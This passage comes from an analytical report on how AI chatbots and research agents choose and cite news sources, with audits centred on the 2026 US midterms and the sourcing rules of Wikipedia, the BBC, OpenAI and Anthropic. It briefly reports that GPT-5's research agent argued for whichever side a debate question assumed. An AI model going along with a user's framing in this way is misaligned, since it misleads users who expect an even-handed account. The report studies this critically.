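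Even the 40% drop is less dramatic than it sounds, because GPT-4o mini's answers grew from an average of 87 words to 140 when it searched:

- Without search: 87 × 0.025 ≈ 2.2 tentative words per answer
- With search: 140 × 0.015 ≈ 2.1 tentative words per answer

The model seems to have hedged about as often as before but made more plain statements. Words expressing certainty, such as "always", also became rarer, though by a smaller proportion.

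Less hedging may be an improvement on questions with a known answer, since there is little need to hedge when the answer is in the text the model just retrieved. It would be a fault if the sources disagreed and the response no longer reflected that. Huang and colleagues think search may lead models to present uncertain information with unwarranted confidence, but their questions were mostly undisputed, so their results can't settle this.

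Answers also often leave out the name of the newsroom that did the reporting. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) tested this at McGill University with 140 articles that seven Canadian outlets published in February 2026. They asked small, inexpensive models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI about the subject of each article, with web search on. The basic version of the question didn't mention the outlet or ask for sources.

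Answers covered some of the article's distinctive content, such as its main findings or the people in it, at rates ranging from 54% for OpenAI's model to 81% for Google's. Across the four models, 52% of answers linked to at least one Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. Depending on the model, only 1% to 16% of answers named the outlet that had published the article.

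When the question named the outlet and asked for sources, the models named it far more often, with rates ranging from 74% of answers for Grok to 97% for Claude. Bridgman and Owen conclude that leaving out the name is a design choice. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the question supplied the name and a model could just repeat it.

The low figures may also reflect which version of a story the models read. Models covered distinctive reporting from 64% of paywalled articles, close to the 70% for free ones, probably because other sites often carry the same story. A model that reads a free version and cites it is reporting its source accurately. In one check, Claude's app attributed details from the *Toronto Star*'s report on a cancelled housing project to *Toronto Life*, which was free to read. Such citations also make independent sources harder to count, because the *Star*'s reporting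 can reach the reader under another outlet's name.

### Why some outlets dominate

Publishers' decisions to block AI companies have the clearest effect on which outlets are cited. The think tank IPPR describes the BBC as Britain's most popular news outlet but found no links to it in ChatGPT or Gemini. In City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, OpenAI confirms that it respects the choice of publishers such as BBC News not to let ChatGPT use their content.

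Comparing Google's Gemini and AI Overviews comes close to a natural experiment on the effect of publishers blocking access. At the time, a publisher could keep its pages out of Gemini without affecting its place in Google Search, but could not do the same for AI Overviews. The BBC was the most-cited outlet in AI Overviews and was absent from Gemini. The products differ in other ways, but no other obvious difference would explain the BBC's complete absence.

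Blocking crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, doesn't always keep an outlet from being cited. Perplexity cited the BBC in 36% of its answers even though the BBC blocks its crawlers. According to Tobitt, Perplexity says it respects such blocks, but it has also used other companies' crawlers. OpenAI's models gave the BBC 0.8% of their news citations in Yang's data from spring 2025, so the BBC's block on OpenAI may have become stricter since then or may not have covered every version of OpenAI's search.

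The effect of payment on which outlets are cited is harder to assess. AI companies pay some publishers for the right to use their articles, and the *Guardian* announced such a deal with OpenAI in February 2025. The think tank IPPR found that some tools rely heavily on licensed outlets, such as the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times*, according to Digital Watch's *AI news needs ‘nutrition labels’, UK think tank says*. In an early check on 1 November 2024, a reporter for Poynter (2024), an American journalism institute, found that only 32 of the first 100 links from ChatGPT searches came from sites without an OpenAI deal. In the same article, Felix Simon, a researcher at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, warned against drawing conclusions from anecdotes.

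Deals alone probably don't decide which outlets appear. Reuters, which Poynter counted among the sites without an OpenAI deal, received more citations from OpenAI's models than any other outlet in Yang's data. The *Guardian* received only 0.6% of citations in the same data, just after its deal began. It was also the most cited outlet in Gemini, which a deal with OpenAI can't explain. An AI company will also tend to sign deals with large, respected outlets that its models might have cited anyway. Deals could still matter, for instance by giving a model the full text of an outlet's article when it can see only a snippet of a competitor's.

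Search ranking probably explains much of what Google's tools cite. AI Overviews shared most of their top sites with Google's ordinary results, and Gemini's choice of news outlets resembled Google News more than any other model's did. Google's rankings explain less of what OpenAI's models cite, but OpenAI doesn't publish its own rankings for comparison.

The models' own preferences must play some part, because experiments that swapped only the source names found strong preferences. How much these preferences contribute in deployed systems is unknown. The models Yang studied cited much the same outlets as others from the same company, despite having different settings. A shared search system could matter more than the individual model, but models from one company also tend to share training data and methods.

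Quality is the most favourable explanation, but it can't be the whole one. Reuters and the Associated Press have reporters around the world, publish quickly and correct their mistakes, so a model that cites them often may be making a sound choice. But if quality decided everything, the tools would converge on the same outlets, and the BBC would not rank first in two of them and be missing from the other two.

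None of these audits can fully separate the causes. Yang acknowledges that observational data can't show whether the model or the search system is responsible. The other audits have the same limitation because they recorded the links in the answers but not the search results that the models received and didn't cite. IPPR's data come closest to isolating one cause, the BBC's block. To isolate the effect of a deal, researchers would need to run the same questions shortly before and after it began and compare the outlet with similar ones that had no deal.

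### When concentration helps the reader

There are good reasons to concentrate citations on reliable outlets. A system that links to the Associated Press instead of ten newspapers carrying its story will score as more concentrated, but it sends the reader to the original and makes clear that the story has only one source. Minici and colleagues worry about narrower lists partly because they see each outlet as typically representing a distinct editorial perspective, but this is much less true of sites that mostly republish than of newspapers with their own reporters.

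Citing more outlets can also mean citing worse ones. In Yang's data, Perplexity's models cited about twice as many news outlets as OpenAI's (1,430 against 707), but a smaller share of Perplexity's citations went to high-quality outlets. More variety doesn't help someone who asks whether a vaccine is safe if the additional sites get the science wrong.

The defence is strongest for facts that a good newsroom can check, such as whether the government has raised the minimum wage and by how much. It is weaker when reputable outlets miss the same thing, as they may when officials agree. Relying on one outlet also spreads its mistakes further, because no second report contradicts them.

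The argument that a system can favour an outlet because it is accurate is weakest for disputes over values. The *Guardian* leans left and the *Telegraph* leans right, and both employ professional reporters. In IPPR's sample, ChatGPT cited the *Guardian* far more often. A reader who asked ChatGPT whether Britain should raise its minimum wage would be much more likely to get links to the *Guardian* than to the *Telegraph*, and the *Guardian*'s accuracy would not correct that imbalance.

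## Audits of answers to political and election questions

Miyazaki and Thompson studied answers about the 35 US Senate races of 2026. They recorded the models' searches as well as the links in the answers, which shows how early the models' sourcing diverges. They asked five models the same question about each race every day from 17 October to election day, 3 November, and collected more than 15,750 answers, or about five per model, race and day. The question was simple and open-ended, so each model had to decide whether a voter needed to know how to vote, where the candidates stood or who was ahead.

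### From searches to citations

The table covers four of the five models.

| Model | What it looked up | News outlet it cited most |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Candidates' positions, and hardly ever polls | Associated Press |
| Claude | Polls in 30% of answers, candidates' positions in 6% | Yahoo |
| Gemini | Candidates' positions, and hardly ever polls | PBS |
| Grok | Candidates, issues and how to vote | *New York Times* |

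The models also cited different kinds of sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth went to candidates' campaign sites. Claude cited mostly news, along with Wikipedia and polls, and almost never cited government or campaign sites. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that averages polls.

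Neither mix is better for every voter. A campaign site is first-hand evidence of a candidate's promises, but it won't include criticism of them. News stories may include that criticism, but a voter whose answer draws mainly on poll stories could learn who is winning without learning what either candidate would do about the minimum wage.

Most pairs of models shared fewer than 10% of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day. Chance explains some of this difference, since repeated runs of ChatGPT had a page overlap of only 0.29 in the test by Jiang and colleagues. But the overlap between models is well below that, so a voter's choice of chatbot largely determines which sources the answer draws on.

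The choice of sources may also affect accuracy. In October, the Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for a nonprofit on questions about how to vote. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises an NPR report, 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and in 5.9% the errors could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in ten of ChatGPT's. These results fit the citation patterns, since GPT cited state election offices, the authorities on their own deadlines, far more than Claude did.

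The two tests are different and only roughly comparable, though, and both OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the report. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an audit by a research institute that studies disinformation, found no clear correlation between what models cited and how accurate they were. It also found that citations leaned heavily towards government sites for ordinary questions and towards news for questions containing misleading claims. A model's mix of sources therefore depends partly on the questions in the audit.

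Headline failure rates depend on what the auditor counts as a failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI in which 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error, so at least 54% failed only on bias or sourcing, which are much harder to judge than a wrong date.

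### The same search results, different citations

The LLM Election Observatory, an MIT project, has collected models' answers to a wider range of questions about the 2026 midterms, such as whether fraud is likely to play a role and which party will win the Senate. MIT researchers ran a similar exercise in 2024. According to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*, they queried 12 models almost daily from July to November with more than 12,000 prompts and gathered over 16 million responses.

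The Observatory's data give some evidence about the political leaning of cited sources, which the Senate study's categories don't capture. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) sampled articles that models had cited in September for five of the Observatory's questions. Hagar wanted three left-leaning, three centrist and three right-leaning articles for each question, based on AllSides' ratings of the outlets. For three of the questions, the data contained only four of the nine right-leaning articles needed. Like the scarcity of right-leaning outlets in Yang's data, this shortage could be due to the search engine or the model.

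Hagar's own experiment helps to separate the two. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered the five questions using a search tool that always returned the same ten articles, in shuffled order. Nine were the politically balanced set, and the tenth contained a false claim or conspiracy theory. Hagar scored the first three articles that each answer cited:

balance = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / articles counted

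An answer that cited two left-leaning articles and a centrist one would score −0.67. All six models leaned left on average, from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The search results were balanced, so the lean came from the models' choice of what to cite first. That choice may have been reasonable, because Hagar didn't match the articles for quality and had to find a third of the right-leaning ones outside the Observatory's data, which may have answered the questions less well.

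The models mostly avoided the false article. OpenAI's three models never cited it, while Claude Opus 5.5 cited it in 24% of answers, Sonnet 5.5 in 26% and Fable 5.1 in 6%. The Claude models typically cited about seven of the ten articles, so they would have cited the false one in about 70% of answers if they had chosen at random. An answer can also cite an article to reject it.

Hagar mainly studied memory, the notes an assistant keeps about its user. Placing the note "The user likes to read [outlet]" before the question made that outlet 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations. A note that the user was a Republican moved the balance 0.125 to the right, which is like replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A note that the user was a Democrat had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. When the note described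 someone who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election's integrity, Opus 5.5 cited the false article in 54% of answers instead of 24%.

Memories from users' real accounts seem to matter less. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 Americans ask election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts just before the vote, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, which were not told the memory setting, rated the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. The sources did not differ substantially between the two settings.

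The two results are compatible because Hagar put a single relevant note before every question, while a real user's notes may be mostly about recipes and work, and ChatGPT decides which of them to use. The Princeton figures are preliminary, but the researchers attribute the slant to what the answers emphasised, so an audit of citations alone would have missed it.

### Sites that pose as local newspapers

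Some political groups publish websites that look like local newspapers. The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator both appeared in time for the state's close Senate race. American Independent Media runs one and One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans, runs the other, but readers could not tell this from the names. The names are also easy to confuse with the Juneau Independent, an unconnected news outlet that reported who runs the two sites.

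NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether chatbots cite partisan sites that look like news outlets and published the results in Politico in September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) summarises the audit. NewsGuard's analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and collected 168 answers. At least one such partisan site appeared in 81 answers (48.2%). The rates ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. These percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, of which 7 and 17 would be the answers with such sites. Small differences between chatbots mean little with so few answers.

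Only one of the 168 answers in the audit identified a site it cited as partisan. The text of 7.7% of answers named no source except a partisan site, though other links sometimes followed. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, which could explain the gap without any political preference in the models.

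NewsGuard built its prompts around sites it had already picked out, so the 48.2% rate doesn't apply to election questions in general. The company also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but another auditor might use different criteria to distinguish partisan lookalikes from small political newspapers.

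NPR found a similar pattern in House races. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) describes how NPR's reporters wrote 37 questions and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search each one once on 22 and 23 October. ChatGPT cited a network of sites posing as local news in 19 answers. Gemini cited none of them and declined to answer seven questions. None of the sites appeared on Google's first page of results, although one had ranked above Ballotpedia, an established election guide, earlier that month, before Google acted against that site.

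When asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first for having the most detailed published plan, and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. All 16 stories the Beacon had published were about McCann. It belongs to a group of 37 sites that went up on 15 September, and all but one of them were registered within eight minutes. Many of the sites' articles are written as questions and answers, and every site has a plain-text file listing its articles for AI systems, which few websites have.

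NPR could not find out who ran the sites. McCann did not respond to its questions, and both another candidate promoted by the network and the Democratic Party's House campaign committee denied involvement. A chatbot therefore couldn't have named the owner, but it could have detected and reported that the Beacon covered only one candidate.

Chatbots can also often cite sites that don't pose as local outlets. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, reports *Washington Post* tests in which ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief, an election site that one man built with AI, in 22% of election answers, and Copilot cited it in 75%. Claude first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but by the *Post*'s second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief as well.

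### Why thinly covered races are the most exposed

National newspapers and agencies write hundreds of articles about a close Senate race, and a new website has to outrank them to appear among ten search results. In a House district, the local paper may have published only four relevant articles. Someone could use a language model to write 16 more in an afternoon and would then control 80% of what a search can find. A city council race may have no coverage at all. NPR asked ChatGPT about five Michigan council candidates covered by another site in the network, and ChatGPT cited that site every time.

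*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), a study of AI information services for a referendum in Iceland, discusses a 2025 audit in which leading chatbots repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network in a third of their responses. Later research attributed this more to data voids, the term researchers use for niche questions on which little authoritative material exists, than to wholesale poisoning of the web. The Icelandic study warns that a small language has the same weakness, since many of the study's questions had few or no reliable pages in Icelandic.

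The usual checks also fail when few pages discuss a candidate. The model probably learned nothing about the candidate in training, and there is no second article to contradict the first. A page written to match the likely question has a further advantage, because Wan and colleagues found that models favour pages that look relevant. The answer about McCann may even have been accurate. If only one candidate has a website publicising his plans, his plan will be the most detailed one a search can find, whatever his opponents have told voters in person.

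Senate races get more attention than almost any others on the ballot, so the Senate study is a poor guide to the worst cases. The House and council questions are a better test of what a model does when it has few sources to choose from.

### Why the same chatbots can catch foreign propaganda

In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard published a test in which chatbots did better than search engines. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that NewsGuard's researchers wrote 30 questions from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The testers collected 180 answers from six chatbots and 120 first pages of results from four search engines.

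The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge it in 12 answers (6.7%). The search engines failed 18 times (15%). A page of results counted as a failure only if all its relevant links gave false information, so a page with one correction among several false reports passed. This standard was lenient toward the search engines, which strengthens the finding that chatbots failed less often. However, AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the ordinary links did, so generating an answer isn't an advantage in itself. Google objected that the questions were rare and that some supposed failures still gave useful context.

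A false story is easier to challenge than a flattering one. Whether Russia shelled the monastery is a matter of fact, and reporters from many countries had covered the attack. The Beacon's articles promoted a candidate without necessarily stating anything untrue, so a fact-check might have found nothing to correct. The question "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" also contains a claim the model can check, while a model can answer a question about who cares about affordability by repeating what the candidates have published.

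Models reject even plainly false claims more often when fact-checkers have covered them. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had. A model that doesn't reject a false claim may hedge rather than endorse it. In the ISD audit, no model affirmed misleading election claims more than 4% of the time, but Gemini gave ambiguous or hedging responses to 18% of them.

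The two tests also measured different things. In August, NPR and NewsGuard judged whether the answer challenged a falsehood, whereas the audits of lookalike sites counted links. A chatbot could cite a propaganda site while debunking it, or use the Beacon as a source for an answer that contained nothing false. The comparison with search engines reversed in October, when a network that ChatGPT cited in half its answers did not appear on Google's first page of results, so neither kind of system is safer in general.

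### Research agents on debate questions

Research agents, which search for several minutes and write long reports, might be expected to find both sides of a dispute. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, tested this in August 2025 with 303 questions, of which 168 came from the debate website ProCon. A language model split each answer into statements, labelled those on the debate questions as for, against or neutral, and checked every statement against the text of every source. The main measures were:

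- One-sided: the answer lacks either statements in favour or statements against.
- Overconfident: the answer is one-sided and its tone scores 5 out of 5 for confidence.
- Unsupported: the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports.
- Citation accuracy: the share of citations whose source supports the statement.

All the figures in the table are percentages. The paper gives two values for Gemini's citation accuracy.

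| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7 | 15.2 | 12.5 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5, web search | 69.7 | 16.4 | 58.9 | 31.4 |
| You.com, deep research | 63.1 | 19.6 | 74.6 | 72.3 |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1 | 5.6 | 97.5 | 58.0 |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1 | 11.2 | 53.6 | 40.3 or 50.3 |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8 | 0.0 | 90.2 | 62.1 |

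The two GPT-5 rows are the most informative because they compare a quick search with a long one from the same company. Deep research more than doubled citation accuracy and cut unsupported statements by almost four-fifths, but more than half of its answers to debate questions were still one-sided. This suggests that an agent can get much better at supporting its statements without searching much harder for opposing views.

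The wording of the questions probably contributed to the one-sided answers. One question was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", which calls for arguments on only one side. When Narayanan Venkit and colleagues gave GPT-5's research agent opposite versions of the same debate, it argued for whichever side the question assumed. The one-sidedness scores therefore reflect both a failure to find opposing evidence and a tendency to go along with the user.

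The measure of one-sidedness is also crude, because a single opposing statement is enough for an answer to count as two-sided. This favours long answers. GPT-5's research reports averaged 142 statements and Gemini's 24. If each statement had a 3% chance of giving the other side, 99% of reports of GPT-5's length would count as two-sided, but only 52% of reports of Gemini's length. The real gap was smaller, but length may account for part of it. On a question of settled fact, an answer that gives only one side may also be correct.

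The citation figures come from a judge whose verdicts correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators. About 15% of the links led to pages that the researchers' tool couldn't read, often because of paywalls, so some statements may have counted as unsupported only because their source was inaccessible. The finding that 97.5% of Perplexity's relevant statements lacked support is especially doubtful, because its reports averaged about six citations, of which 58% were accurate. For both figures to be right, nearly all of the accurate citations would have to belong to statements that the judge considered irrelevant.

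Citation scores vary by benchmark. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent, close to the DeepTRACE figure, to 94% for Claude with search. On another, built from 100 tasks that resemble real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tasks and scoring differ, so these results don't replicate DeepTRACE or show whether citations have improved since, and none of these figures measures one-sidedness.

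### Sources that an AI wrote

The person behind the Ballot Brief used AI to build it, and the digital security firm that traced the Beacon's network suspects that AI was used there too. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how common AI-generated material is among cited pages. They submitted 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the products' own websites. Most of the questions came from real users. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers were able to extract text from 19,154 of them.

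The researchers ran the text through Pangram, a program trained to tell AI writing from human writing. It labelled 3,056 pages, about 16%, as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Political questions had the lowest share of the three subjects, at 11.1% of all the pages cited, including those the researchers couldn't read.

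Allaham and Diakopoulos tested the detector before relying on it. It correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts that they had assembled. It did much worse on 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material, where it missed 31.4%. Nobody could confirm that AI had written every one of those articles, but if so, and if the detector misses as many pages elsewhere, the true share would be

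16% / (1 − 0.314) ≈ 23%

The detector could also have flagged too many pages. The human texts all dated from before 2022 and came from research abstracts, Wikipedia, Reddit and news articles. Pages that someone wrote and then polished with AI are harder to classify, and the detector flagged pages in an American government archive of medical papers, where such polishing seems likely. So 16% is a reasonable lower estimate of the share of cited pages that involved a good deal of AI writing, but it is not an estimate of the share that were unreliable.

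For disputed questions, the bigger concern is that sources may not be independent. One person can now produce dozens of differently worded pages that make the same case, and a model that counts pages will treat them as agreement. Readers are unlikely to notice. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages and found no disclosure that AI had helped write them.

### From a citation to a vote

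A link to the Kalamazoo Beacon doesn't prove that the Beacon changed the answer. After hearing from OpenAI, NPR asked ChatGPT the same question five more times. All five answers cited the Beacon, but only some of them still described McCann's plan as the most detailed. To measure the site's influence, a researcher would have to remove it from the search results and ask again, which outsiders can't do with ChatGPT.

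Research agents are harder still to study this way, because removing one page may change every later search. *Search Shapes Conclusions* proposes using logs of the agent's search to correct for pages it was unlikely to select. An auditor with only the finished report can't make this correction. Even with the logs, if the agent had no chance of selecting some pages, the method can give only a range for what the full evidence would have supported.

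The effect on votes is further removed. Suppose a district has 350,000 voters. Hagar cites a September 2026 survey in which 11% of registered voters had used chatbots for election information, which would be 38,500 people here. If half of them received an answer that cited a lookalike site, and one in a hundred of those changed their vote because of it, the site would have moved

350,000 × 0.11 × 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 193 votes

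That could decide a very close race but would go unnoticed in most. Only the 0.5 comes from the audits, which used questions written to find the problem. Nobody has measured the last number in the calculation, and the survey figure is uncertain too. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites estimates that 8% to 40% of American adults use AI for election information, depending on how pollsters ask.

The available evidence gives some reason to expect chatbots' answers to have only a small effect on voters. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in California, Florida and South Dakota, where participants held 202,521 conversations with a chatbot in the run-up to the midterms. Only 1,501 of them (0.74%) mentioned the elections, though the researchers' keyword search may have missed some. The net effect also depends on what voters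 would have read otherwise. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an experiment in which using a chatbot increased people's political knowledge as much as using Google Search did. These findings don't rule out an effect in a council race, where a few dozen votes can matter and the chatbot may have only one site to cite.

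## Rules for good sourcing and the disagreements among them

An auditor who faults Claude for rarely citing state election offices, or ChatGPT for citing a site that covers only one candidate, is applying a rule about what a good answer should cite. Encyclopaedia editors and broadcasters wrote such rules before AI developers did, and Wikipedia's rules on sources are still far more specific than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has written about contested topics.

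### Rules for editors and reporters

Wikipedia's editors have to describe every significant view that reliable sources have published, and give each view space in proportion to its prominence in those sources. They call this due weight. An editor writing about the minimum wage decides how much space to give the view that it costs jobs by looking at how prominent that view is in reliable sources, not at how many voters or fellow editors hold it.

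When reliable sources contradict each other, a Wikipedia editor attributes each claim to whoever made it and doesn't state either as fact. If the two sides are about equally prominent, the editor describes both, preferably using a source that describes the dispute without taking part in it. The editor leaves out views that only a tiny minority holds, except in articles about those views. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales argued in 2003 that such a view doesn't belong there even if it is true and an editor can prove it.

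That makes sense for a site that almost anyone can edit, because other editors can't easily tell whether a stranger's proof is sound, but they can check whether a good journal has published it.

Under the rules on reliability, editors judge a source for the particular claim, so a publisher's website is good evidence that a book exists but not that it is worth reading. They prefer a review of the research to a single study. Ten newspapers that carry the same agency story count as one source, and an article that barely changes a press release is no better a source than the press release. Editors may use biased sources if the text makes clear whose opinion it is giving. Since 2018 they have kept a list that sorts frequently discussed outlets into five categories, starting with "generally reliable", though a listing is neither approval for every use nor a ban.

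Search agents could use several of these rules. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested gave a table extra weight just because it appeared twice. The rule on agency stories would forbid this. Wikipedia doesn't accept its own articles as sources, yet every system that Huang and colleagues audited cited Wikipedia more than any other site.

The weakness of due weight is that it depends on which sources count as reliable. Suppose 12 of 20 publications on the minimum wage find small job losses and eight find large ones, so the "small losses" view has 60% of the literature. If editors decide that five of the eight are unreliable, that share rises to 80% (12 of 15). The editors may be right about all five, but their decision about reliability has also changed how the article presents the balance of the debate. Due weight also reproduces any narrowness in the sources. If good newspapers mostly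 report what officials are arguing about, an article that follows their proportions will do the same.

The BBC's standard is "due impartiality", which means that the balance required depends on the subject. In a 2011 policy on science reporting, the BBC Trust, then its governing body, warned programmes against false balance on settled matters. Reporters may still include a fringe view, which Wikipedia would usually leave out, but they must scrutinise it and tell the audience how credible it is.

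The experiments on false balance support the BBC's approach when audiences will hear the fringe claim anyway, because stating the weight of evidence and rebutting the denier both helped. But the warning against false balance applies when scientists agree, so it is less useful to a reporter covering the minimum wage, on which economists disagree.

### What AI developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave, has its own version of due weight. On a topic with several perspectives, the model should fairly describe the significant views, especially those supported by reliable sources, and give the strongest arguments for each. It should divide its attention according to the views' "level of acceptance and evidential support".

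Those two criteria can conflict. If most economists hold one view and the three best recent studies contradict it, acceptance favours the majority view, but evidence may favour the studies' findings. OpenAI doesn't say which criterion should take priority. Its rule also doesn't specify whose acceptance counts or what makes a source reliable, questions that Wikipedia's editors have argued over for two decades.

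OpenAI separates factual questions, where the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support, from ethical ones, where it should generally give context without taking a stance. Exceptions include slavery, which the model should plainly call wrong. This separation is hard to apply to questions that mix facts and values. One of OpenAI's examples of a good answer, on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, presents less investment and slower growth only as effects that opponents expect. It cites nothing and omits whether economists, who study this question, have found such effects.

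Two of OpenAI's other rules bear on sourcing without mentioning it. Under the first, the facts in an answer to an objective question shouldn't change with the user's phrasing. GPT-5's research agent seems to have broken this rule in 2025, when it argued for whichever side of a debate the question assumed. Under the second, a model grading a mathematical proof should give it the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria, which is what a name-swap experiment tests. OpenAI doesn't extend this rule to the names of news outlets, and it has a decent reason not to, because a newspaper's name, unlike a student's, can be evidence about the quality of the work.

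OpenAI has since revised the document, but its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the rule on objectivity in their summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions. The August revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for questions such as the one asking why Ukraine bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled.

Anthropic's aims are similar but put more emphasis on consensus. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should try to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Claude should also keep to the facts, prefer neutral terms, and be able to state each side's case in words that side would accept. These aims therefore don't require Claude to present two sides of a settled question. But they don't explain how Claude should recognise a consensus, and they don't cover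 how to choose sources. Anthropic includes them in the standing instructions that Claude receives in Anthropic's own apps, but developers who build on Claude can set different instructions.

### What the developers test

Both companies have published tests of political bias, but neither test measures how models choose sources. Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair approached the same topic from opposing political positions, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two answers matched in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. In a later update on elections, Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

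A model could do well on this test and still take all its information from one newspaper. The grading could also reward false balance, because an honest model would lose marks when the evidence is lopsided and it can't offer equally strong evidence for both positions. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition and that other measures might give quite different results.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic put in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded the answers for five faults, including covering only one side when several were legitimate. OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. That share is out of all responses, most of which have nothing to do with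 politics. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of the total would be 1% of the political ones. More importantly, OpenAI excluded web search behaviour from the test because separate systems handle retrieval and source selection, so the figure doesn't cover which outlets ChatGPT cites.

### Whom to believe

The written rules combine four ideas about whom to believe, and the ideas conflict more than the rules admit.

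Wikipedia comes closest to deferring to institutions with a record of accuracy. The best argument for deference is that a reader of an article usually can't see whether the reporter phoned the council or whether the figures exist. If an outlet has checked facts and corrected its mistakes for decades, the reader has some reason to trust its reporting, and a long record is much harder to fake than an article. The Kalamazoo Beacon was about five weeks old when ChatGPT cited it, so a model that required a record would have ignored it. But requiring a record also excludes honest new outlets, and it doesn't protect against a mistake that all the good institutions share, as they did over the Gulf of Tonkin.

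Others would have a model present the range of serious views and let the reader decide. Anthropic takes this position where consensus is lacking, and Bennett's norm for journalists supports a similar approach when officials shut out majority opinion. Readers can't tell when a model has left out an argument, so including it lets them judge it for themselves and reject it if it is weak. The difficulty is deciding which views are serious. Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, questions the site's present reference to "significant views" and wants its original neutrality policy back. He has a point, because choosing which views are significant already settles much of the dispute. Yet without any such filter, an answer about vaccines would have to include every theory about them on the internet.

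A model could also judge the evidence with little regard to who states it. OpenAI's phrase about evidential support points toward this approach, while Wikipedia forbids its editors from interpreting original research themselves. Reputation is a substitute for checking claims directly, and a model that can read the methods of forty wage studies needs that substitute less than a reporter on deadline does. Of the four approaches, only this one could catch an error that every institution has repeated. But a model can't confirm by reading a study that anyone collected the data, so it still has to place some trust in people. Models have also judged evidence poorly in experiments, where a single harmful page often overturned a correct answer about health.

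The remaining idea is to let users choose the sources they trust. OpenAI partly accepts this. It lets users and developers override the default of objectivity, and it considers forming opinions a core part of human autonomy. If one company picks the sources for everyone, its mistakes mislead everyone, and a government that wants to change the answers only has to pressure that company. There is also no expert list to defer to on questions of value. However, people can't choose sources they have never heard of, and if they choose five like-minded outlets, the agreement among them will look like confirmation.

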